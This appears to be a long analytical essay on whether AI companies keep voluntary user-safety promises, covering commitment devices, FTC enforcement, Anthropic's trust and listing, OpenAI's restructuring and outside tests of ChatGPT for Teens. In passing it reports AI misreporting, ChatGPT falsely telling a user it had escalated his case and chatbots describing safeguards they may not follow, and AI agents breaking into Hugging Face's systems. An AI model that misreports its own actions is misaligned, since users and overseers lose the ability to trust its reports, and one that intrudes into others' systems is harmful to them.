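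Virginia's legislators have kept up the threat of AI regulation. In *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots*, Thompson (2026) reported on 9 October that legislators had approved priorities for chatbot rules, including child safety, parental controls and mental health risks. Four days later, state delegate Cliff Hayes said that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027, according to Kutner (2026) in *Delegate*. On the threat view, if the legislature delays again, companies will make fewer new promises and begin to neglect the ones they made to avoid a law.

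## The view that companies can bind themselves

Virginia's legislature may delay again, and other states may too. Without a law, a company that wants its promises to last needs something else to hold it to them. Some people think the company can arrange this itself, using a self-binding device. While a promise is still easy to keep, the company gives up the freedom to change its mind, or puts at risk something it will lose if it breaks the promise.

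Even a sincere promise can be hard to trust, because a company's incentives can change. Suppose the managers of a chatbot company honestly intend to keep romantic role-play away from teenagers. Two years later, a rival has taken a fifth of their young users, investors are restless, and half of those managers have left. The company now has more to gain from breaking the promise than from keeping it. Anyone who saw this coming had reason to doubt the promise from the start, so the company gets less credit for it even in the years when it keeps its word.

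The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by limiting their own options. He pointed out that a corporation's "right" to be sued allows it to make promises that others will rely on. Few people would lend money to a company they couldn't take to court. Oliver Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, compared such arrangements to the old practice of giving hostages. The party making a promise hands over something of value and loses it if they break the promise.

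### How much a hostage must be worth

In the game between two firms, a firm that expected to lose 3 a year from scandals and lawsuits still gained 1 a year by dropping its safeguard. A hostage changes the firm's decision if the expected loss from forfeiting it is more than 1. If outsiders detect half of all breaches, a hostage worth slightly more than 2 is enough. If they detect one in ten, the firm must put up more than 10, which is everything it earns in a year before paying for the safeguard. Making breaches easier to detect can therefore work as well as raising the penalty.

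Williamson noted that someone holding a hostage, meaning something a party forfeits if it breaks a promise, may invent a breach if they would profit from keeping it. The best hostage is therefore valuable to the giver and of little use to the holder. If a chatbot company promised to pay a parents' group $50 million for every broken promise, the group would have a reason to allege breaches even when the evidence was weak. The company might do better to have an independent arbitrator decide whether it had broken a promise, and to have the money go to a charity with no part in the dispute.

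A company that puts up something valuable as a guarantee of its safety promise can often change the terms before breaking the promise. It will either change the terms or risk losing the guarantee, whichever harms it less. A $50 million penalty offers very little protection if the board can cancel it at its next meeting.

### Eight devices and four questions

When judging a commitment device, it therefore helps to ask who can change it, who can see a breach, who can enforce it, and what the company loses if it breaches it. The table gives typical answers, which vary with the device's terms.

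| Device | Who can change it | Who can see a breach | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published test with a date | The company | Anyone, once the date passes | Usually nobody | Embarrassment |
| Outside audit | The company, when the contract ends | The auditor, and the public if the auditor may publish | The auditor, by withholding approval | A bad report |
| Board committee | The full board | The committee's members | The board, by replacing managers | A manager's job |
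| Advisory council | The company | Members, if the company tells them | Nobody | Resignations |
| Corporate charter | The board and stockholders together | Directors and some stockholders | Stockholders, in court | Legal fees, possibly a court order |
| Trust that elects directors | Whoever the trust's terms name | The trustees | The trustees, by replacing directors | A director's seat |
| Contract with a customer | Both parties | The customer | The customer, in court | Damages or a lost account |
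| Public statement | The company, for the future | Anyone who can compare it with practice | Consumer protection agencies and some consumers | A legal order, and fines for breaking it |

A published test works best when the company fixes the date and the pass mark in advance. For example, a company could promise to publish its models' scores on long conversations about suicide by 1 March, and not to launch a model that scores below 90%. Outsiders can check whether it keeps that promise. Without the date, the company can always say the results are coming. But the company still writes the test and can make it easier.

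A company that hires its auditor for one year at a time can replace a strict one, so a long contract that gives the auditor a right to publish would bind the company more firmly. An advisory council has even less power. OpenAI's council, for example, could not block the erotic mode it opposed.

Contracts do well on all four questions because the customer must agree to any change and can sue. A school district could contractually require a chatbot company to keep its crisis alerts running and to pay a fixed sum for each month without them. But few customers ask for this, and individual users get standard terms that usually let the company change the product.

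### Public statements and the Federal Trade Commission

Consumer law can hold companies to their public statements. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices even where no chatbot law exists. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that would affect their choices. "We alert parents when we detect a serious risk of self-harm" could meet that test if it were false, but "We care deeply about young people" probably could not. Companies that fear the FTC therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague, which makes the promises less useful to everyone else.

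Deception law also mostly requires a company to tell the truth about what it does, not to keep doing it. A company that announces the end of a safeguard and then removes it may have deceived nobody. The law is stricter when people have already relied on the old promise. In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, an education company that had rented out customers' personal information after promising not to share it. The company had then rewritten its privacy policy to cover information it already held. It had to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

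The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order against the company and fine it for breaking that order. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 FTC order about privacy. Such an order turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty that the company can't cancel on its own.

The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude. CBS News (2026) reported in October, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received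 similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could impose significant costs and change how it designs its models.

The subpoenas could help outsiders detect a breach, because only internal records can show that a company knew its safeguard was failing while it advertised it. But they are only demands for documents and may not lead to a penalty. The inquiry would be good evidence for the consumer-law route if the FTC compared a specific promise about users with the company's practice and obtained an order over the difference. A case about cybersecurity would provide little evidence about whether this route works for promises on wellbeing. The White House has also shown little interest in the route. When President Trump listed agencies that could deal with bad actors in AI, he included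 the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball observed, not the FTC.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to bind itself by changing who chooses its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, describes the aim as a legal structure that could "commit the company to safety and responsibility" while still letting it earn profits for investors. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could weigh the public's interests against those of stockholders. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this form does not make directors answerable to the public, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them.

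Anthropic created a trust to be a stockholder with a different purpose from the others. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. It owns a special share that carries no right to profits but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

The hardest of the four questions is who can change the arrangement. Anthropic expected trustees to agree to most amendments, but it also wrote "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without them. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call these provisions a kill switch. They think the kill switch makes the trust safer for investors, because trustees who fear dismissal won't go too far, but they accept that it also makes trustees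 more likely to do too little.

Outsiders have had trouble checking the terms. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) examined the charter as it stood in early October and found no way in it for other stockholders to override the trust. loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Another unpublished document, a voting agreement, might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways.

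Anthropic then filed to sell shares to the public, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is right, outside investors matter less to the trustees than Fried and Reiter supposed, and people inside the company matter more. Employees might defend a safeguard that investors wanted to drop. But many of them own shares, and Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note arguing that such employees will care more about profit than the social mission.

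The trustees receive advance notice of some major actions, which according to loops include handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Removing a crisis banner is a much smaller decision. Anthropic designed the trust mainly for extreme events and says it does not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The trust therefore benefits Claude users only indirectly, if it picks directors who take users' wellbeing seriously.

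To enforce anything, the trustees must replace directors, who can then replace the chief executive. This power weakens if they don't use it. One of their four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October, so for about five months the trust lacked the board majority it had a right to. Three of the remaining directors were chosen by the trust and three by stockholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

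The trustees have also changed. Anthropic named five when it announced the trust, and only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was among the four serving in October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The other three are a national security specialist, a former head of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and it is even less of a body for user wellbeing.

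### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. The listing kept the trust's right to elect four of the seven directors (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026), but gave the founders control of the other three seats. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote. This share has no economic rights (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), so the founders could give away nearly all their wealth and keep their votes. The share lapses once the company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If a majority of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of public stockholders.

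Founder control can protect a promise or endanger it. Public investors who dislike an expensive safeguard can sell their shares, but they can't vote the founders out. They also can't save a safeguard that the founders want to drop. However, Delaware law requires the board to propose a charter change before stockholders vote on it, so the founders would normally need the support of some of the trust's directors to rewrite the company's public purpose.

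A listed company must also tell investors far more, and its stockholders can sue if it misleads them. Stockholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public's interests if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The figures that Lichtenberg and Zinner report imply that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion in its first days of trading. At that value, the listing lowered the stake needed to sue from about $30 billion to $2 million. Such suits are still hard to win, because courts defer to directors who made an informed, disinterested and rational decision.

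Gadinis (2026), in slides for a law class, describes another route, through directors' legal duties. Delaware boards must maintain systems to monitor risks critical to the business, and the state's Supreme Court enforced this duty in 2019 against the directors of an ice cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak. Gadinis argues that a verdict finding a chatbot's design unreasonably dangerous would make consumer safety such a risk. Stockholders could then sue directors who failed to monitor it. Damages from these suits normally go to the company, so a bereaved family would need a separate claim.

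Going public also changes a company's temptation to break its promises. Anthropic estimates it will keep about $117 billion from the share sales, so it has less need to weaken a safeguard to get through a bad quarter. But Zinner reports that it has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. It can't meet these commitments without growing rapidly.

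### OpenAI's terms with two attorneys general

OpenAI's earlier structure failed when it was tested in November 2023. The directors of its nonprofit parent had complete authority on paper and were supposed to put humanity ahead of investors. They fired Sam Altman, apparently in part over safety, but about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees made that authority useless by threatening to leave for Microsoft. The board reversed its decision, and most of the directors left.

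In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Because it had begun as a nonprofit overseen by Delaware and California, it needed to satisfy both states' attorneys general. According to Fried and Reiter, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business and can veto major transactions. Its Safety and Security Committee can block the company's actions on safety and security, and on those subjects the directors must ignore investors' interests.

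These terms are harder to change than Anthropic's because OpenAI made them with the attorneys general, public officials who have no financial interest in the company. Investors also have no power to cancel them. The attorneys general can enforce the terms, and a blocked launch could cost OpenAI a great deal. A parent who thinks the company has neglected teenagers can complain to the attorneys general but can't make them act.

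The weak point is detecting a breach. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so most of the people who oversee the company also run it. The phrase "safety and security" is also open to argument. A model that encourages suicide clearly raises a safety question, but a decision to make a chatbot slightly more flattering may never reach the committee. OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Jesse Fried said in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that this matters little because the duties agreed with the attorneys general remain. Fried was more concerned that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the company's structure made it hard to list on the stock market.

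These terms may no longer count as self-binding, since two public authorities helped write them, but they show how a company can become bound by a promise it can't cancel alone. OpenAI's founders chose the nonprofit form in 2015, long before they knew how it would constrain the company, and the company later had to negotiate with the states over it.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six AI companies signed at the White House, combines several of these devices. Duball explains that the companies are to adopt internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the staff who oversee those controls enough power. Outside parties are to assess the companies, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review internal progress reports.

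The announcement included no means of enforcement. A company that abandoned its audits would break a commitment that Trump called "morally binding", and would face criticism and perhaps the White House's anger. Each company could presumably withdraw just by announcing it. Board committees would see some breaches, but the public would learn of them only if a company, an auditor or an employee disclosed them.

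Whether oversight staff have enough power is probably the hardest part to verify. Duball recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is much harder for an auditor to check whether executives will listen to such concerns during a rushed launch than to confirm that the company has appointed someone to raise them.

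Supporters see the agreement as a beginning. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a blog post for the libertarian think tank Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the agreement a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but with questions still open. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force. Even without legal force, a company that falsely told customers it had passed an independent audit could face a claim of deception.

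The commitments mainly concern what powerful models can do and whether companies can control them. They offer little to a lonely or suicidal user, although a company with strong internal controls may run all its safeguards better. The newest pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, is broader. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reported on 4 December that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of its ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organises conferences, drafted the principles after a meeting with King Charles III, but it cannot fine companies that ignore them.

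### Amending the device

The main objection to all of these devices is that the people who made them can usually amend them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post written before the listing, argued that Anthropic had not shown that its trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Such a trust has to act against people with enormous sums at stake, and its drafters could accidentally make it too weak to do so. Anthropic has since shown that its structure can change. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve new voting power for the founders. Willison (2026) noticed that the company had also reworded its public purpose after 2021, replacing "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" with humanity's long-term benefit.

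If a device is hard to amend, the party it restrains may escape it altogether. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts, lawsuits and losses of billions of dollars in Unilever's market value followed. Unilever then gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the directors wanted, and later spun off its ice cream business. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians whom investors can't remove may do too much as well as too little. Their two cases, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI in 2023, both involved sudden, drastic decisions. Directors who insisted on a crisis banner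 would be unlikely to provoke a similar reaction.

Defenders of self-binding can accept that companies can amend most of these devices, but argue that doing so still takes effort and can draw attention. Anthropic had to ask its shareholders before it gave the founders more votes, and journalists found out. A researcher also obtained the earlier wording of the company's purpose from Delaware's state records. Moving a promise from an internal policy into a charter or a contract therefore gives staff, customers and legislators a chance to object before a change takes effect.

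The value of that delay depends on how long the temptation lasts. Suppose a company would gain the same amount each month by dropping a safeguard, but amending its commitment device takes six months. If the temptation is a three-month race to launch a model, the race will be over before the amendment takes effect, so the company gains nothing by amending. If a laxer rival will be drawing users away for five years, the company misses the first six months of the gain and gets the other fifty-four.

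## Do companies do what they promised?

A company can leave a promise unchanged on its website for years without keeping it. People who think the market rewards safeguards expect companies to keep at least the promises that customers can check, while those who think competition gradually weakens promises expect companies to neglect safeguards that are expensive and hard to see. Researchers have looked for evidence in companies' documents, in their products, and in chatbots' answers to questions about their safeguards.

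### Scoring what companies publish

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team resolved their disagreements.

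The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
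| Having people attack models in search of weaknesses | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protecting unreleased models from theft | 17% or 23% |

The score for marking AI-generated content is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and mostly received the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%, still the best result. The paper reports two averages for protection against theft because its text lists Palantir among the companies with no points, but its results table gives it full marks.

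The 53% figure measures how many items companies published evidence of carrying out, which may differ from the share of promises they kept. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company that protects its models well has good reason not to describe how, and it would then score zero on that item, the same as a company that does nothing. A company that carried out 24 of the 30 items and published evidence for two thirds of them would score 53%, as would a company that carried out only 16 and published evidence for all of them.

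The scoring can also be too generous. Meta earned the child protection point for partnering with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. All seven original signatories earned the child protection point, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot has good crisis safeguards or none. No other indicator deals directly with vulnerable users.

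A related indicator measured whether companies empower their trust and safety teams, which handle harmful uses of a product. To earn the point, a company had to name such a team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection did, though other companies may have strong teams that they don't describe.

All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which customers want to know, but few showed that they had a programme to detect staff who might steal a model. This fits the business case for safeguards, but the scores can't show that the market made companies keep some promises and neglect others. Companies would publish the attractive information and keep quiet about the rest even if they kept every promise.

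The study also can't show that signing changed what companies did. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%, although both groups had more than fifteen months before scoring ended. The researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that, within six months, signatories publish a report of what they did for each commitment and what they would have done anyway. Anthropic already has a page that matches its commitments to its actions.

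### Testing ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

If a safeguard is part of a product, outsiders can test it without the company's help. The Youth AI Safety Institute, the testing arm of Common Sense Media, ran a full set of tests on ChatGPT's teenage accounts before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, then repeated them after the launch. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from the six weeks after it.

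Some protections held. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and romance, and it generally gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound, and in some areas better than before the launch.

ChatGPT was less reliable at referring teenagers to someone who could help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

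| Content of the response | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT made 74% of warranted referrals (third row), three points lower than before. That drop is about six responses out of 201 and could be chance, so the new version probably did not cause the missed referrals that news coverage emphasised, but it did not fix them either. The hotline figures changed more. The share of responses naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use.

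Other results also got worse. Before the launch, nearly every response to the crisis prompts contained a question, often a check on whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Afterwards only 13% did. Responses became about half as long, which may help a teenager in distress, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth. When testers asked ChatGPT to do their homework with Study Mode switched off, a reminder about Study Mode appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT did the work every time, up from about 80% before the launch.

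Several promised changes had little visible effect. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the model should not be "the friend of a teen". Yet both before and after the launch, when a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me". OpenAI's rules for minors forbid first-person violent role-play even if it is not graphic, but ChatGPT acted out a scene about a shooting after saying it would keep it non-graphic.

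OpenAI had also promised teenagers more frequent break reminders. Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several conversations, so ChatGPT seems to measure the length of each conversation rather than the time a teenager spends in the app. Parents can also set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable. These shut the app down, but a teenager could get round them by changing their device's time zone.

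The comparison has limits, some of which the Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the launch may not explain the differences. The institute did not calculate how often its scorers agreed, and it did not test voice mode. The testers also followed scripts, and real teenagers may mention a crisis less directly. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. Such funding would normally raise a suspicion of leniency, but this assessment shows little sign of it.

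### The dispute over parental alerts

OpenAI objected most strongly to the test of parental alerts. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as four teenagers, of whom one was suicidal, one self-harmed and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert, even though the testers disclosed the problem explicitly from the first few exchanges.

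The institute's wider tests, on accounts in use for weeks, produced four alerts. Before the launch, a linked account sent 541 prompts that warranted a crisis resource and triggered two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, another account sent 251 such prompts and triggered two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the subject. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

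OpenAI told Axios that much of this testing took place before the parent and teenage accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than the roughly three hours required, and others for longer. Its director, Tom Siegel, told NPR that several of the accounts linked for longer also sent no alerts.

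OpenAI's objection weakens the institute's conclusion about account history. The new accounts had little history and had only recently been linked, while the older ones had weeks of history and had been linked for weeks, so comparing them can't show whether history or time since linking matters. Accounts that had been linked for more than three hours but had no history would help separate the two, but the institute has not said how many there were. That number matters because a working system that caught half of such conversations would miss all of them a quarter of the time with two accounts, but less than 2% of the time with six.

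The objection is only a partial defense of the safeguard, because a parent who links the accounts on the evening they become worried will get no alerts for several hours. OpenAI didn't explain this delay on its help page until it had reviewed the institute's draft.

Timing also matters for age prediction. Testers registered several accounts with an age of 19, then behaved like young teenagers for seven days. They sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as middle school and puberty, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its answers but never moved them to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that the system deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, during which users get some added protections. A seven-day test is therefore too short to show that age prediction fails, although two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to use the adult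 version.

OpenAI also said its own larger-scale data showed hotline resources appearing more often to users under 18 during the same period. Both sides could be right, because a company that counts every hotline its product displays would record unnecessary referrals as progress, while the institute's main figures cover only cases where a referral was warranted. The psychiatrists thought none of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one for 27 of them.

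### How other chatbots rate

The Youth AI Safety Institute also rates other companies' products, on a five-level scale from minimal to unacceptable risk. By mid-2026 it rated Anthropic's Claude a moderate risk and xAI's Grok an unacceptable one. It rated ChatGPT a high risk until the October assessment lowered the rating to unacceptable.

A chatbot with a moderate overall rating can still be unsafe for a teenager in distress. Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with a Stanford Medicine laboratory and found all four fundamentally unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health. The chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but consistently failed to recognise other conditions.

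These ratings measure risk, not whether a company keeps its promises. A company that promises nothing can still get the worst rating. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* counts a severe harm as an unacceptable risk even if it happens infrequently, so that rating doesn't imply that most of a product's safeguards fail. ChatGPT's lower rating is not evidence of decline either, because the institute had added tests and merged two earlier assessments, one of which had already rated ChatGPT's mental health support unacceptable.

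### Asking the chatbots

*Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), published in the Balsillie Papers series, compares what four companies publish about users' welfare with what their chatbots say. The researchers searched the companies' websites and technical documents around the end of 2025. They then asked an older and a newer model from each company the same five questions. One question was what protocol the model follows if a user expresses thoughts of self-harm.

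| Company | Self-harm policy on its website | Users' welfare in its technical documents | What its newer model answered about self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Tests for child safety and harmful content | It gives crisis resources and refuses to help with self-harm |
| OpenAI | Yes | Emotional dependency, signs of mental illness and an advisory council | It suggests emergency services if danger is imminent |
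| xAI | No | Limited, but mentions manipulation and sycophancy | It follows a set protocol when the risk is "genuine and imminent" |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Limited | It spoke in generalities and described other companies' systems |

The clearest mismatch was at xAI. Its website had no policy on self-harm, but according to Grok 4's output, the model followed its protocol "every single time". DeepSeek's website did have a policy, and its older model listed seven steps, but its newer model could not describe a protocol of its own.

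However, a chatbot is an unreliable source on its own safeguards. A model trained on enough text about crisis protocols can describe a good one even if it doesn't follow it. ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had escalated his case. When asked about privacy, GPT-4o answered that OpenAI does not train on conversations unless users opt in, while GPT-5 answered that OpenAI may do so unless they opt out, so at least one answer was wrong.

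The researchers acknowledge that chatbots are not designed to give verified information about themselves. They did not put the models through a simulated crisis, so Grok's answer is not evidence of how it responds to a suicidal user. They found that newer models mostly described more specific protocols, and took this as a sign that developers respond to users' concerns. It could equally mean that newer models write more detailed answers.

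The finding about accountability is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a chatbot's answers. On their websites, none of the four companies named a staff member, manager or director in charge of ensuring that its AI treats users responsibly. A user whose complaint is not resolved therefore has no specific person to hold accountable.

### Insincerity, technical failure or a vague promise

When a product doesn't do what its maker promised, the company may never have seriously meant to keep the promise, it may have tried and failed, or the promise may have been too vague for anyone to tell whether it was kept. A transcript of a bad conversation looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence.

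| Explanation | What staff knew at launch | What happens after outsiders report the gap | How independent judges read the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | The safeguard did not work, and nobody had the job of fixing it | The gap remains, even if it is cheap to close | They agree that the company broke it |
| Technical failure | Their tests looked good, or they were still working on it | The gap narrows | They agree that the company broke it |
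| Vague promise | They were working to a different reading of it | The company defends the product as it is | They disagree |

Study Hours, which let parents choose when ChatGPT acts as a tutor, are an example of a vague promise. A teenager can leave the tutoring mode by deleting one word from a message. The institute called this a failure, but OpenAI confirmed to Fried that it was intentional and that education experts and teenagers had advised on the design. OpenAI's help page accurately describes the feature as letting parents choose when new chats *start* in Study Mode. But Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026) that parents who took the announcements at face value would expect a chatbot that doesn't simply do the homework.

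Companies can also choose to make promises too vague to test. Before the tests, Engadget asked OpenAI which conversations about eating disorders would trigger an alert. OpenAI answered only that any conversation indicating possible "serious self-harm" could lead to one. A test that produced no alert wouldn't contradict that answer. OpenAI could make a testable promise by publishing fifty example conversations and committing to send an alert within an hour in nine out of ten conversations like them.

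Vagueness can be measured by giving several people the same promise and the same evidence and counting how often they agree. Wang and colleagues in effect did this. Their two scorers disagreed on 24% of the first scores, and the researchers named the ambiguous wording of the commitments as a main reason. Nobody has published a similar figure for OpenAI's promises to teenagers. Scorers would probably agree often about the ban on violent role-play, because it leaves little room for interpretation. They would agree less about "Encourage real-world support", because ChatGPT now recommends trusted adults more often but hotlines less often.

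Siegel is inclined to think OpenAI was insincere, or at least indifferent. He told Fried that the launch felt like "a marketing announcement" without the engineering work to support it. The timing partly supports this, because the eating disorder alerts went live on 10 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI announced them. But announcing a feature too early doesn't show that the company didn't intend to build it.

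OpenAI's failures look more like hurried engineering than a secret plan to put engagement first, because only some of them would have kept teenagers talking. ChatGPT often ended its responses in a crisis with an offer to continue, and an hour into a conversation about disordered eating it asked a tester to rate it on the App Store. But the follow-up questions that disappeared would have prolonged conversations, and the ban on romance, which held, removes one of the main attractions of companion chatbots. The request for a rating probably came at that moment because nobody had connected the feature that asks for ratings to the one that recognises a crisis, not because anyone chose the timing.

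Companies still choose to hurry, however, and a company that sincerely wants a safeguard can assign too few engineers to it. Budgets and test results from before the launch would show whether OpenAI did this. Golin, one of the child safety experts Engadget interviewed, wanted to know how many chats OpenAI flags and reviews each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each. OpenAI has these figures, but outsiders will probably see them only if a regulator, a court or an auditor demands them.

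The Youth AI Safety Institute tested AI mental health apps made for teenagers and found that explicit disclosures of the same kind led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Fast alerts are therefore technically possible, although ChatGPT would raise more false alarms because so few of its conversations involve a crisis.

A second round of tests would help most, since a failure that persists starts to look like decoupling. But a repeated failure would be stronger evidence for some safeguards than for others. Teenagers can escape Quiet Hours because the feature follows the clock on their device. OpenAI could fix this by following the parent's schedule instead, so technical difficulty will be a poor excuse if the workaround still works in a year. Making ChatGPT stop talking like a friend is harder, because its warmth affects everything it writes and many users like it. The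 friendly manner has already persisted through both rounds of testing, and another failure could reflect either technical difficulty or OpenAI's reluctance to lose those users.

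## Do safeguards hold when they cost users or revenue?

Outsiders rarely know how much a company loses by keeping a safeguard, so they can rarely tell how much it would be willing to lose. In a few cases the tradeoff has become public because an executive named the growth the company was giving up, investors complained about a risk, or customers protested. Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI. The two most detailed are its plan to allow erotica and its attempts to replace a model that some users loved.

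### The plan to allow erotica

In August 2025 the video journalist Cleo Abram asked Sam Altman to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning. According to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*, Altman thought for five seconds and answered that OpenAI hadn't put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT yet. He had just said that some features would "really juice growth or revenue" but work against the company's long-term interest in staying on its users' side. Elon Musk's rival AI company, xAI, had made the opposite choice in July by introducing an anime companion in lingerie, as Futurism's *A Company of Integrity* (2025) noted.

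Two months later Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. In August he had boasted about restraint but had not promised to maintain it. Still, OpenAI was proposing to remove a working safeguard. It had barred developers from using its tools for adult content since 2021, and ChatGPT itself refused most such requests.

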